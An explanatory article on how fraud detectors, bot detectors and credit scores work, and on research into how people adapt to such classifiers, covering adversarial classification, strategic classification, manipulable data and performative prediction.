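# Fraud detection, bot detection and credit scoring when people adapt to the classifier

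## What do fraud detectors, bot detectors and credit scores do?

Fraud detectors, bot detectors and credit scores automatically sort people and their transactions. A bank uses a fraud detector to pick out payments that a thief may have ordered, a website uses a bot detector to tell software from human visitors, and a lender uses a credit score to judge how likely an applicant is to repay. In machine learning, all three are called classifiers, which are models that assign an input to a class, such as fraudulent or genuine, automated or human, or likely or unlikely to default. A classifier works from features, which are measured properties of the input, for example the amount of a payment or the share of a credit limit that a borrower has used. Most classifiers combine the features into a single number, the score, and assign the class according to which side of a threshold the score falls on.

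The people behind these inputs have a stake in the result, and many of them can change the features, which is the particular difficulty of this subject. Payment providers across the European Economic Area reported €4.2 billion of fraudulent payments for 2024, 17% more than the year before, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). This was only about 0.002% of the total value of payments. For the euro area alone, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) gives a newer figure of €1.9 billion for the second half of 2025, up 8% on a year earlier, based on data from the Central Bank of Cyprus.

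### A card payment

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe five layers of control used to check a card payment to an online shop. They modelled these layers on the system that their industrial partner ran.

The terminal first checks whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the purchase, whether there have been too many attempts and, for a chip card, whether the PIN is right. For an online payment, the card issuer's server has to respond within a few milliseconds. The payment then goes through blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand, using only the information in the payment request. The real rules are confidential, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give an invented example that denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. A blocking rule has to be right nearly every time because each mistake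 turns away an honest customer.

A payment that clears both layers goes through, but the system keeps checking it using more information. The original request contained raw features: the amount, time, merchant and card brand. The system adds aggregated features, which it computes from earlier transactions on the same card or at the same terminal. These include the cardholder's average weekly spending, the number of purchases so far that day and the location of the last purchase. With aggregated features, the system can flag a purchase that is ordinary in itself but unusual for the cardholder.

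Two layers, scoring rules and a statistical model, use the enlarged set of features. The scoring rules, also written by hand, assign a score to a suspicious pattern. For example, a second payment within an hour of one on a different continent might score 0.95. The statistical model, which the bank has trained on past transactions with known outcomes, estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once and can pick up combinations that no investigator would have thought to write down. In Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data*, even a decision tree with only two levels of questions, trained on real card transactions, found such a pattern across features. The main fraud pattern it found was payments at a terminal with recent fraud, on a card that had made at least 14 payments in the previous 24 hours.

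Investigators are the last layer. They look at the highest-scoring transactions, call the cardholders and record each case as fraudulent or genuine. They can check only a few alerts a day, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model the alerts as the *k* riskiest transactions of the day, where *k* is the number the team can handle. The score needed to trigger an alert then depends on staffing as much as on any judgment about risk. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* notes that some newer systems send the most suspicious cases straight to the cardholder, for instance by text message, but warns that too many messages can reduce the customer's trust.

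In this scheme the model runs just after the bank authorises the payment, and its main use is to stop the next fraud on the same card. Other companies score payments before the money moves. Visa claims to evaluate more than 500 attributes of each transaction in about a millisecond. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. Under the defaults in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk ones through, though a business on a suitable plan can queue those for human review. A business can also ask for extra authentication, which inconveniences a suspicious customer without refusing the sale.

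European Union law provides for a similar choice. A payment provider may skip the second identity check on some remote payments, but only if its real-time analysis finds none of six specified warning factors. In an answer about this exemption, the European Banking Authority explains that the analysis should look for abnormal spending and consider the locations of the payer and payee.

Speed matters most when a payment can't be reversed. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on Pix, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank. In the simulator, the bank can refuse an outgoing payment, pass it and make it final, or hold it for a human to review. A hold can last at most 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the payment settles by default.

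*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of a transaction into three groups, according to what the fraudster knows and controls. The fraudster controls some features, such as the amount, and knows others but cannot change them, such as the card number. The rest are unknown to the fraudster, especially the history of the card and the terminal, from which the bank computes its aggregated features. This division is a modelling assumption, and a thief who has planted malware on the victim's phone may know much more. It explains why banks value history so highly, because stealing a card number does not reveal how its owner shops.

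An investigator's call can establish within the day whether a payment was fraudulent. Otherwise the bank waits for the cardholder to notice and dispute the charge, and if nobody complains for some weeks, it counts the payment as genuine.

### A visit to a website

A request for a web page often passes through an intermediary such as Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare gives requests a bot score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Glossary*, a score from 1 to 29 means the request was likely automated, and a score from 30 to 99 means it was likely human. Lower scores are therefore worse, the reverse of Stripe's scale.

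The features describe the request and the machine that sent it: the network address, the technical details that the browser transmits, the pace and order of page views, and on some sites the movement of the mouse. Cloudflare's *bot score*, a page of its technical documentation, describes a division of labour similar to the one in payments. Hand-made heuristics compare every request with a database of known malicious fingerprints, which are combinations of technical details that identify the software behind a request. A confident match gets a score of 1. A machine-learning model handles more sophisticated bots, which leave no such obvious trace.

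Website visitors have more control over the features than people making card payments do. Nearly everything the website measures comes from the visitor's own machine, and someone who writes the software on that machine can choose much of what it sends. Changing the reputation of a network address, or a pattern that appears only across thousands of requests, takes more money or effort.

A bot detector's score estimates only how likely it is that software sent the request. The website's owner decides whether to let the visitor in, slow the connection, present a challenge such as a puzzle, or refuse the request. In many cases nobody finds out whether the score was right, because there is no equivalent of a phone call to the cardholder. A website can count how many visitors solve its challenges, which Cloudflare calls the Challenge Solve Rate, but a solved puzzle is weak evidence that the visitor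 is human if software can solve it too.

### A loan application

Credit scoring is a slower process. When someone applies for a loan, the lender typically requests their file, or a score computed from it, from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of borrowing. The usual features are whether the person has paid earlier debts on time, how much of their available credit they are using (credit utilisation), how old their accounts are and how often they have recently applied for more credit. The lender may add income and employment from the application form. FICO scores, the best known in the United States, mostly range from 300 to 850, and higher is better.

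Borrowers and lenders share control of these features. Banks report payment records to the bureau, but the records reflect what the borrower did. A borrower can lower utilisation within a month by paying down a card, but cannot make an account age faster. Stated income is whatever the applicant wrote, until somebody checks it.

A credit-scoring classifier estimates the probability that a borrower will default, which lenders commonly define as being at least 90 days late on a payment within the first year or two. The lender approves or refuses an application by comparing the score with a cut-off, and often uses the same score to set the interest rate or credit limit. The lender has to wait many months to learn whether an approved borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because it made no loan.

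### Four ways a decision can turn out

Each of these decisions falls into one of four cells. "Bad" means the class the operator is looking for: fraudulent payments, unwanted bots or loans that will default.

| | Classifier flags the case | Classifier passes the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Case is bad** | Caught | Missed |
| **Case is legitimate** | False alarm | Correctly passed |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts. Recall is the share of bad cases that the classifier catches: caught ÷ (caught + missed). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad: caught ÷ (caught + false alarms). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the classifier flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed). The last two are easy to confuse because both include false alarms. Low precision means that investigators make many pointless phone calls, while the false positive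 rate is the chance that an honest customer's card is declined.

The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to the class being detected. It is tiny for card payments. The EBA and ECB count 17.06 million fraudulent payments among 111.05 billion in 2024, or 0.015% (about one in 6,500). The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, which are mostly online, and 0.003% for payments made in person. With a base rate that low, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real frauds. Defaults are far more common among loans, and automated requests are common on many websites, so a false positive rate that is excellent for one of these tasks may be poor for another.

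Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If a business lowers its blocking threshold from 75 to 65 on Stripe's scale, it will catch at least as many frauds as before and refuse at least as many honest customers. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* encourages businesses to choose a named setting, from "maximize protection" to "maximize revenue", instead of adjusting this single number. Each setting has separate models and thresholds behind it, but the trade-off is the same. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues conclude that a detector should be tested by counting the frauds among the *k* alerts that investigators see, because a measure that averages performance over every possible threshold mostly describes alerts that nobody will open.

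### Who is on the other side

Payment fraud sets the classifier against an adversary, someone in the bad class who changes inputs to pass as legitimate. The EBA and ECB found that the fraudster placed the order in about 97% of fraudulent card payments, typically with stolen card details. With credit transfers, however, the more common method is to talk the victim into sending the money, which accounted for 74% of the fraud by value in 2024. The genuine account holder then makes the payment, perhaps on the usual phone and with the right password, so features that describe the device or login are normal. Detection has to rely on other features, such as the recipient's account or the unusual size of the payment.

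Bot detectors deal with a mix of harmful and useful programs. Cloudflare's examples of harmful bots are programs that hoard a shop's stock or carry out credential stuffing, the mass testing of stolen passwords. But search engines also depend on bots to read the web, and Cloudflare has a category of "verified bots" for harmless automation like this. A newer case is the AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out tasks such as browsing and buying on its own. An agent that orders groceries for its owner is automated, but the shop may welcome the order. A bot score indicates only whether a request is automated, so the site has to decide separately whether to refuse it.

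Most people who apply for credit want a loan and intend to repay it. Criminals do apply under false names, but that is a fraud problem. Other applicants who change their features to get a favourable decision, whether or not they are qualified, are best called strategic applicants. Some of these changes are gaming, which alters a feature without changing the chance of repayment. Others are improvement. For example, a borrower who pays down debt raises their score and may well become more likely to repay, which benefits the lender. It would therefore be a mistake for lenders to treat every response to the score as an attack, as a fraud team might.

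### The assumption of a fixed distribution

All these models are built with ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that training cases and future cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution. This distribution, *P*, generates pairs of *x*, the features of a case, and *y*, its true class. A developer looks for a classifier *f* that makes few errors on the training cases, then measures its error on other cases held back from training. If future cases also come from *P*, the measured error is a fair estimate of future error, and a larger test sample makes the estimate more precise. If they come from a different distribution, the estimate may not be fair.

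The inputs to an app that classifies plants from photographs change when people buy better phones, when spring comes early, or when the app spreads to a country whose plants were missing from the training set. These changes can cause errors, and the developer can fix many of them by collecting new pictures and retraining the classifier. But the plants don't change their appearance in response to the classifier. They have nothing to gain from the label, and the distribution of their photographs does not depend on *f*.

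A fraud detector has the same problems as the plant classifier, but fraudsters change their methods partly in reaction to it, so *P* comes to depend on *f*. Game theory can state this dependence exactly. Any such change over time, whatever its cause, is called concept drift, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use the term both for fraudsters' new methods and for changes in cardholders' habits, which come with holidays and new shops. The two-question decision tree from the Fraud Detection Handbook shows what may go wrong when fraudsters adapt. It singles out cards with many payments in a day because thieves usually spend as fast as they can once they have a working card. If enough thieves slowed down, the frauds would continue, the rule would miss them, and a growing share of its alerts would fall on honest people who had made many payments that day.

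A fraudster's changes also don't have to look natural. Research on fooling image classifiers usually requires that people not notice the change. Lunghi and colleagues drop this condition for card fraud, since investigators look at only a few of the most suspicious transactions and a payment that gets past the automatic checks has succeeded. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, describes other limits on what a fraudster can change. An amount cannot be negative, and aggregated features depend on the account's activity before the thief gained access.

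Companies that sell fraud detection rely on the assumption that future payments will resemble past ones, but they also prepare for cases where it fails. When a business considers a new risk setting, Stripe uses the last four months of the business's own data to project how much fraud the setting would block and how many payments it would let through. The projection is reliable to the extent that customers and thieves keep behaving as they did in those months. Stripe also offers a control that automatically blocks more payments while it detects an attack on the business, then returns to the normal threshold. This control would be of little use if next month's payments reliably came from the same distribution as last month's.

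## Why does using a classifier change the data it receives?

When a classifier decides whose payments go through, it gives people a reason to change the features it uses. They make the changes whose benefits outweigh the effort or expense, and those changes appear in the next batch of data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes this as a game between two players, one who runs the classifier and one who wants bad cases to pass.

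Engineers already had methods for handling concept drift, typically by giving recent cases more weight. Dalvi and colleagues argued that these methods do not solve the problem because they do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier. A bank that retrains on last month's fraud learns how thieves responded to last month's model, but once the new model is running, the thieves have a different model to respond to.

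### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues tested their theory on spam. In their game legitimate emails arrive unaltered, and only the spammer can change a message, turning *x* into a disguised version *A*(*x*). Each player tries to maximise an average payoff per message:

- **Operator of the classifier:** value of the decision, given the true class, minus the cost of measuring the features used.
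- **Adversary:** value of the decision, given the true class, minus *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*)), the cost of the disguise.

The operator of a spam filter gains from right decisions and loses from wrong ones, and can set a much larger penalty for blocking a legitimate email than for letting spam through. The spammer gains only when spam gets through, so disguising a message makes sense only if that gain outweighs the drawbacks of changing it. A spammer will not rewrite a message so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

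Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists when the adversary's costs take a very simple form, but concluded that computing one is intractable in general. They instead followed a sequence of moves in which the operator trains an ordinary classifier on untouched data, the adversary finds the best response to it, and the operator trains a new classifier to counter that response.

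The ordinary classifier was naive Bayes, then the standard method for detecting spam. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate email, and flags a message if its weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer has to bring the sum down to the threshold at the lowest total cost. Suppose a message is 3 units over. One change would lower the sum by 3 at a cost of 5, a second would lower it by 2 at a cost of 2, and a third by 1 at a cost of 2. The second and third together also lower it by 3 but cost only 4, so the spammer makes both if getting the message through is worth more than 4. With thousands of words, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Rounding the weights makes the search manageable, and it took about half a second per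 email in the slowest of the experiments.

The operator's reply relies on the adversary changing only one quantity in the calculation, the probability of seeing a given message if it is spam. The new classifier recalculates this probability for each message by adding up the probabilities of all the original spam messages whose easiest disguise would be that message. A message that barely looks innocent now counts as suspicious if many kinds of spam would turn into it. A message that looks like spam and could easily have been disguised, but wasn't, now counts as more likely to be legitimate.

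The main test used 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could spend up to 20 units per message. These are the errors when the operator valued one blocked legitimate email at ten missed spams:

| What the spammer may do | Ordinary classifier: spam missed | Ordinary classifier: false alarms | Adversary-aware classifier: spam missed | Adversary-aware classifier: false alarms |
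|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding twenty words to spam emails cut the ordinary classifier's recall from about 80% to zero. A classifier designed to anticipate this tactic recovered nearly all of the lost recall. It also removed both of the ordinary classifier's false alarms, since a real spammer would have disguised those two emails.

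Dalvi and colleagues also trained both classifiers on the linguistics emails and tested them, without an adversary, on a different collection about conferences and jobs. The results were only marginally worse than after training on that second collection. In this experiment at least, an adversary who responded to the classifier did far more damage than a switch to unfamiliar data.

The recovery depended on generous assumptions. The operator knew exactly what each change cost the spammer, and the spammer assumed that the operator had not prepared a reply. When the researchers ran more rounds of added words, the game never settled. Spammers filled their messages with the most innocent-looking words, the next classifier learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the operator's payoff kept alternating between two values.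 The adversary-aware classifier still did better than the ordinary one in every round.

### A published rule that anyone may respond to

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies similar reasoning to people such as school applicants. Its opening example is the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could fill the attic with unread books. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, commonly phrased as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

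Their game has a fixed order:

1. The institution publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection.
2. Each person, whose original features are *x*, chooses the features *y* that make *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible, where *c* is the manipulation cost. This choice is the best response.
3. The institution's payoff is the share of people for whom the decision on *y* matches the true class of the original *x*.

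A person gains 2 when their classification changes from −1 to +1, so a rejected person changes their features if some accepted *y* costs less than 2 to reach, and otherwise leaves them alone. Accuracy is judged on the original features, so every change counts as gaming, like putting books in the attic, which doesn't change a child's ability.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Brückner and Scheffer studied these games for adversarial prediction in 2011. According to Hardt and colleagues, Brückner and Scheffer concentrated on linear classifiers with a cost equal to the squared distance moved, and defined the equilibrium on the available data sample. Hardt and colleagues define the equilibrium on the whole population, so they also have to show that a rule learned from a sample will work on people outside that sample.

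How hard that is depends on the manipulation cost. Their positive result concerns separable costs, which have the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

The cost of a move is an amount that depends on the end point minus an amount that depends on the starting point, and it is never less than zero. A further condition ensures that everyone has at least one option that costs nothing. If the feature is a number of books, going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. More generally, raising each feature can cost a fixed amount per unit, while lowering it is free.

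Under a separable cost, everyone who needs to move can head for the same place, the accepted point with the lowest *c*₂, so the classifier affects who gets in only through that point's *c*₂ value. The institution can therefore replace its rule with a threshold on *c*₂, chosen by trying candidate values on labelled examples. Hardt and colleagues prove that this method comes as close as desired to the best accuracy any classifier could achieve against people who respond, using a manageable number of examples and amount of computing time. It works even where the true classification rule would be too hard to learn by ordinary means, because gaming blurs the fine distinctions that make the rule hard to learn. The best achievable accuracy may still be poor.

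No such shortcut exists for manipulation costs in general. Hardt and colleagues show that getting within a small margin of the best accuracy is NP-hard, even when the costs behave like ordinary distances and the institution knows everybody's true class. The method for separable costs still works when the cost is the minimum of *k* separable costs, as when a person has *k* different ways to raise a score, but its computing time grows exponentially with *k*.

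"Strategic Classification" tested its method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half the reviews were spam. The paper used 15 features and gave each a rough cost based on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing it. Deleting a web address or phone number had a high cost because the message then loses its purpose, while adding words had a low one. To make the comparison with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, fair, the paper gave its own algorithm different costs from those used to simulate people's responses. The algorithm was still more accurate when people gamed even slightly. A hybrid that treated the support vector machine's output as one more feature that is costly to change often did better still. All the responses were simulated, and no spammer saw either classifier.

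The two models differ in who can adapt. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, only the bad cases adapt, which fits stolen cards because the cardholder goes on shopping as before. In Hardt and colleagues' game, anyone can adapt, which fits loan applicants. (Hardt and colleagues group the earlier game with zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but its two payoffs are separate and need not cancel.) A stricter threshold can work if good applicants will also make the extra effort to meet it. If only the bad cases adapt, a stricter threshold penalizes honest people who didn't know they needed to change anything.

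### One threshold and two prices

Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 600. Approval is worth $500 to each applicant, and anyone can fake points for $10 each. Faking is worthwhile only for applicants who need fewer than 50 extra points, so if the lender sets the threshold at 600, everyone with a true score above 550 passes.

The lender can correct for this by raising the threshold to 650. An applicant with a true score of 590 would need 60 more points, costing $600, and gives up. An applicant with a true score of 610 needs 40 points, pays $400 and passes. The lender again approves the people it wanted, except that someone at exactly 600 is equally well off whether or not they fake the extra points. This is the separable case, and Hardt and colleagues' method would find this higher threshold. However, good applicants with true scores between 600 and 650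 now have to pay to fake a higher score too.

Now suppose half the applicants can fake points for $5 each, and the lender cannot tell which half. Those applicants can afford to fake almost 100 points.

| Threshold | $10 applicants pass if their true score is above | $5 applicants pass if their true score is above | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | 500 | Approves unqualified people in both groups |
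| 650 | 600 | 550 | Approves $5 applicants from 550 to 600 |
| 675 | 625 | 575 | Refuses $10 applicants from 600 to 625, approves $5 applicants from 575 to 600 |
| 700 | 650 | 600 | Refuses $10 applicants from 600 to 650 |

The $10 group needs a threshold of 650 and the $5 group needs 700. If true scores are spread evenly over this range, every threshold between the two produces the same number of mistakes, and the lender's choice only changes how many are good applicants refused and how many are bad applicants approved. A more complex rule based on the reported score would not help. To approve a $10 applicant whose true score is 601, the lender has to accept some score below 651, and a $5 applicant with a true score of 560 can reach that score for less than $500.

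*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this problem in general. In its model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. An observer who sees only the final action cannot separate the two. In the loan example, the natural action is the true score, and gaming ability depends on the price of a fake point. A reported score of 650 could belong to an applicant with a true score of 610 who pays $10 per fake point, or to one with a true score of 560 who pays $5.

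Frankel and Kartik find that when incentives get stronger, people's actions reveal more about their ability to game the system and less about what they would do without the incentive. If approval were worth $1,000 instead of $500, one group could fake almost 100 points and the other almost 200, and their ideal thresholds would be 100 points apart, up from 50. They also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who already saw them. If landlords and insurers began to use the lender's score, for example, a high score would be worth more, more people would fake one, and the lender would learn less from it.

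### Using the score less than the data suggest

If the lender cannot separate the groups, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend that it react less strongly to the score than its own statistics suggest. They consider decisions that are a matter of degree, such as the size of a credit limit. The decision-maker tries to match the decision to each person's natural action, using a linear rule that adds *b* to the decision for each extra point of the observed score. People inflate their scores in proportion to *b* times their gaming ability.

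Before anyone games the rule, its best slope is 1. When a naive decision-maker uses that rule, scores rise and the estimate is no longer right. A less naive one collects new data, estimates a new slope, watches people respond again, and continues until the slope in use matches the slope in the resulting data. Frankel and Kartik call this slope the fixed point and give an example in which it is 0.7. They prove that the most accurate rule has an even smaller slope, say 0.6.

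The arithmetic is short if gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action. Let *k* measure how much people vary in their response to incentives, relative to how much they vary in natural action. When the decision-maker uses slope *b*, the slope in the new data is 1/(1 + *kb*²). The average squared error, as a share of the error from ignoring the score altogether, is (1 − *b*)² + *kb*⁴. A *k* of 0.875 reproduces Frankel and Kartik's example:

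| Slope used | Slope found in the resulting data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive rule) | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 (fixed point) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 (most accurate rule) | 0.76 | 0.27 |

The naive rule is barely better than ignoring the score. When the decision-maker uses a slope of 0.6, the slope estimated from the resulting data is 0.76, so a stronger reaction to the score seems warranted. Raising the slope would bring back the gaming that the lower slope had discouraged. The most accurate rule therefore requires the decision-maker to commit to a policy that looks wrong on the latest data.

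In light of these numbers, Goodhart's law can also be read more moderately. Frankel and Kartik quote Goodhart's 1975 statement that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In their example, the regularity weakens more as the pressure increases, so a decision-maker who applies less pressure keeps more of the information.

In some settings, manipulation destroys no information. If people who would score higher without manipulation also find it easier to raise their scores, each type of person can end up with a different score, and the decision-maker can infer the type from the score. Information is lost when some people are good at gaming for reasons unrelated to what the decision-maker wants to know.

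A single lender in a competitive market may be unable to follow Frankel and Kartik's advice to underuse credit scores, because it would lose out to rivals that used them fully and its restraint would do little to reduce gaming across the market. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest reading the fixed point as a prediction of what competition produces, and the flatter rule as something a government might impose or a dominant firm might choose. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) studies another arrangement, in which an intermediary sees several features that people can distort, commits to a formula for combining them, and passes only the score to the decision-maker. A credit bureau could be the intermediary, since lenders that see only the score cannot undo the formula.

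### Stable models and optimal models

Frankel and Kartik's fixed point is an instance of a more general idea. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely, even if no borrower is gaming the system. Economists had studied such predictions for decades, but, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the standard theory of machine learning continued to assume that models do not change the data.

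Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution *P* with *D*(*θ*), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters *θ*. They call a model's average loss on the data that it brings about its performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = average of loss(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The classifier's parameters affect both the loss and the distribution of the data. Ordinary training accounts only for their effect on the loss, because it treats the data as fixed.

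A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a slope of 0.7 is stable and a slope of about 0.6 is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to loans. Take two equally large groups of borrowers whose chances of default would be 60% and 40% if predictions had no effect. Suppose that predicting a risk above 50% raises the interest rate, which increases the true risk by a fifth of the excess over 50%, and that predicting a lower risk reduces it in the same way. The stable model predicts 62.5% for the riskier group, and 62.5% of them default. The optimal model, judged by squared error, predicts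 66.7%, though only 63.3% default. Overstating the risk reduces the lender's prediction error because it moves the default rate further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. But more of the riskier borrowers default, so the model is optimal only by the measure of error that the lender chose.

Accurate predictions are also weak evidence that a model is worth using. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data but whose predictions are still computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which roughly means that no efficient test can tell them apart. The paper treats whether such predictors are worth using as a separate question.

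### When retraining settles down

Retraining is the usual response to changed data, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when it reaches a stable model. Their procedure starts with any model, puts it into use, finds the best model for the resulting data, and repeats. Three quantities decide the outcome:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the population, the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. They measure the shift by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
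- *β* is the smoothness of the loss. A small *β* means that slightly different data or parameters call for only slightly different corrections to the model.
- *γ* is the strength of the loss's curvature. A large *γ* means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so the best model is sharply defined.

If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so if that ratio is one half, the distance at least halves every round. This condition means the population reacts mildly enough that each correction to the model is bigger than the disturbance it causes.

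In Frankel and Kartik's example, repeatedly re-estimating the slope can lead it to settle or to cycle. With *k* at 0.875, a decision-maker who starts with a slope of 1 gets successive estimates of 0.53, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.74, which approach 0.70. If people differed much more in gaming ability, with *k* at 6, the estimates would end up alternating forever between about 0.21 and 0.79. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter fell into a similar cycle.

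Perdomo and colleagues prove that the condition cannot be relaxed. If the sensitivity reaches *γ*/*β*, or if the loss lacks either the smoothness or the curvature, retraining never converges in some cases. They also give a case with no stable model. The outcome is always 1 if the model predicts less than one half and always 0 otherwise, so each round of retraining reverses the previous one.

When retraining converges, the resulting stable model may be good enough. If the loss is sufficiently well-behaved, every stable model is within a distance proportional to *ε* of every optimal one. Otherwise, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

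Strategic classification is a special case of Perdomo and colleagues' theory, in which best responses determine *D*(*θ*) and the optimal model is the institution's best strategy in the Stackelberg game. They simulated it with data on 18,357 borrowers, letting each one adjust three of ten features: credit utilisation, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change. In the full-retraining test, the convergence guarantee covered only the least sensitive population. A procedure that updates the model slightly each time converged for small sensitivities even though none of them met its theoretical condition, so retraining can succeed outside the guarantee. As with the Apontador reviews, the borrowers' data were real but a formula generated their responses.

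This qualifies Dalvi and colleagues' objection to concept-drift methods. Retraining on new data can be enough even when the data depend on the classifier, provided that people respond mildly and the lender is content with a stable model. If people respond strongly, retraining can cycle without settling on a model. Even when it does settle, the result may be a model like the 0.7 slope, which is less accurate than one the lender could have committed to. The evidence on defences covers what happens when companies retrain real fraud models.

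### Unknown costs and imperfect responses

Nearly all of these results assume that the operator knows what manipulation costs and that people respond perfectly. From the outset, Dalvi and colleagues thought each side was unlikely to know the other's costs, though each could probably make a rough guess, and they expected real adversaries often to respond suboptimally.

In the loan example, a moderate error in the estimated price of a fake point leads to a moderate error in the threshold. Suppose the lender sets its threshold at 650 because it believes that a fake point costs $10. If the true price is $8, applicants can afford up to 62 points and everyone from 588 up passes. If the price is $12.50, they can afford fewer than 40, and the lender refuses qualified applicants from 600 to 610. Hardt and colleagues' review-spam test is consistent with this, since their classifier kept its advantage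 when its assumed costs were wrong, although the simulated spammers still responded perfectly to the true costs.

Imperfect responses to the classifier can do more harm. Suppose some applicants never fake points, because they are honest or have not heard of the threshold. Raising the threshold to 650 restores the intended cutoff among those who fake, but also refuses every qualified non-faker below 650. Applicants who never fake act as if fake points had an infinite price, so even with one market price, the lender again has a mixed population that no single threshold can sort.

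Performative prediction avoids some of these assumptions. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this as the main difference between performative prediction and the other models it covers. Performative prediction assumes that the data change smoothly in response to the model, and does not derive the change from what people want. The approach still works when applicants are confused, lazy or half-informed, as long as similar models lead to similar data. But to tell whether retraining will converge, the lender needs to know *ε*, which measures how strongly people react to a change of model, and it can hardly estimate that without changing the model and watching.

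The original theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when the lender uses it. This would not hold if people were still learning how to respond. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response depend on the current state of the population as well as on the classifier, and find conditions under which retraining still reaches an equilibrium. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the original theory by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is closer to the situation of applicants, who see a lender's decisions but never the parameters of its model.

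A thief with a stolen card knows even less than an applicant facing a published threshold, because the thief sees neither the bank's rules nor the card's history. The thief has to find out what the bank will accept before choosing the easiest way to disguise a fraudulent purchase.

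## How do fraudsters learn what a payment system will accept?

How much a card thief can learn about a bank's fraud detector, and at what price, depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford.

### What a card thief controls

A thief with stolen card details wants the bank to approve as many fraudulent payments as possible before it blocks the card. The thief chooses the amount, the time and, within limits, the merchant. The thief cannot change the card's details and usually cannot see the payment history that the bank aggregates into features.

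A thief has some influence over these hidden features, because each fraudulent payment becomes part of the card's history. But to push an average or a count to a chosen value, the thief would have to know how the bank computes it and which earlier payments it includes, as Lunghi and colleagues point out in the FRAUD-RLA paper. Merchant features are even less accessible to the thief. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues give the example of the average number of recent frauds at a terminal, which customers and thieves generally cannot see.

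Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system, since any secret may leak. The FRAUD-RLA paper instead assumes that a thief may know how the bank builds its features and what kind of model it uses, but not the model's trained weights, which change over time. Malware on the cardholder's device could reveal the card's history, but planting it takes far more work than stealing or cloning a card.

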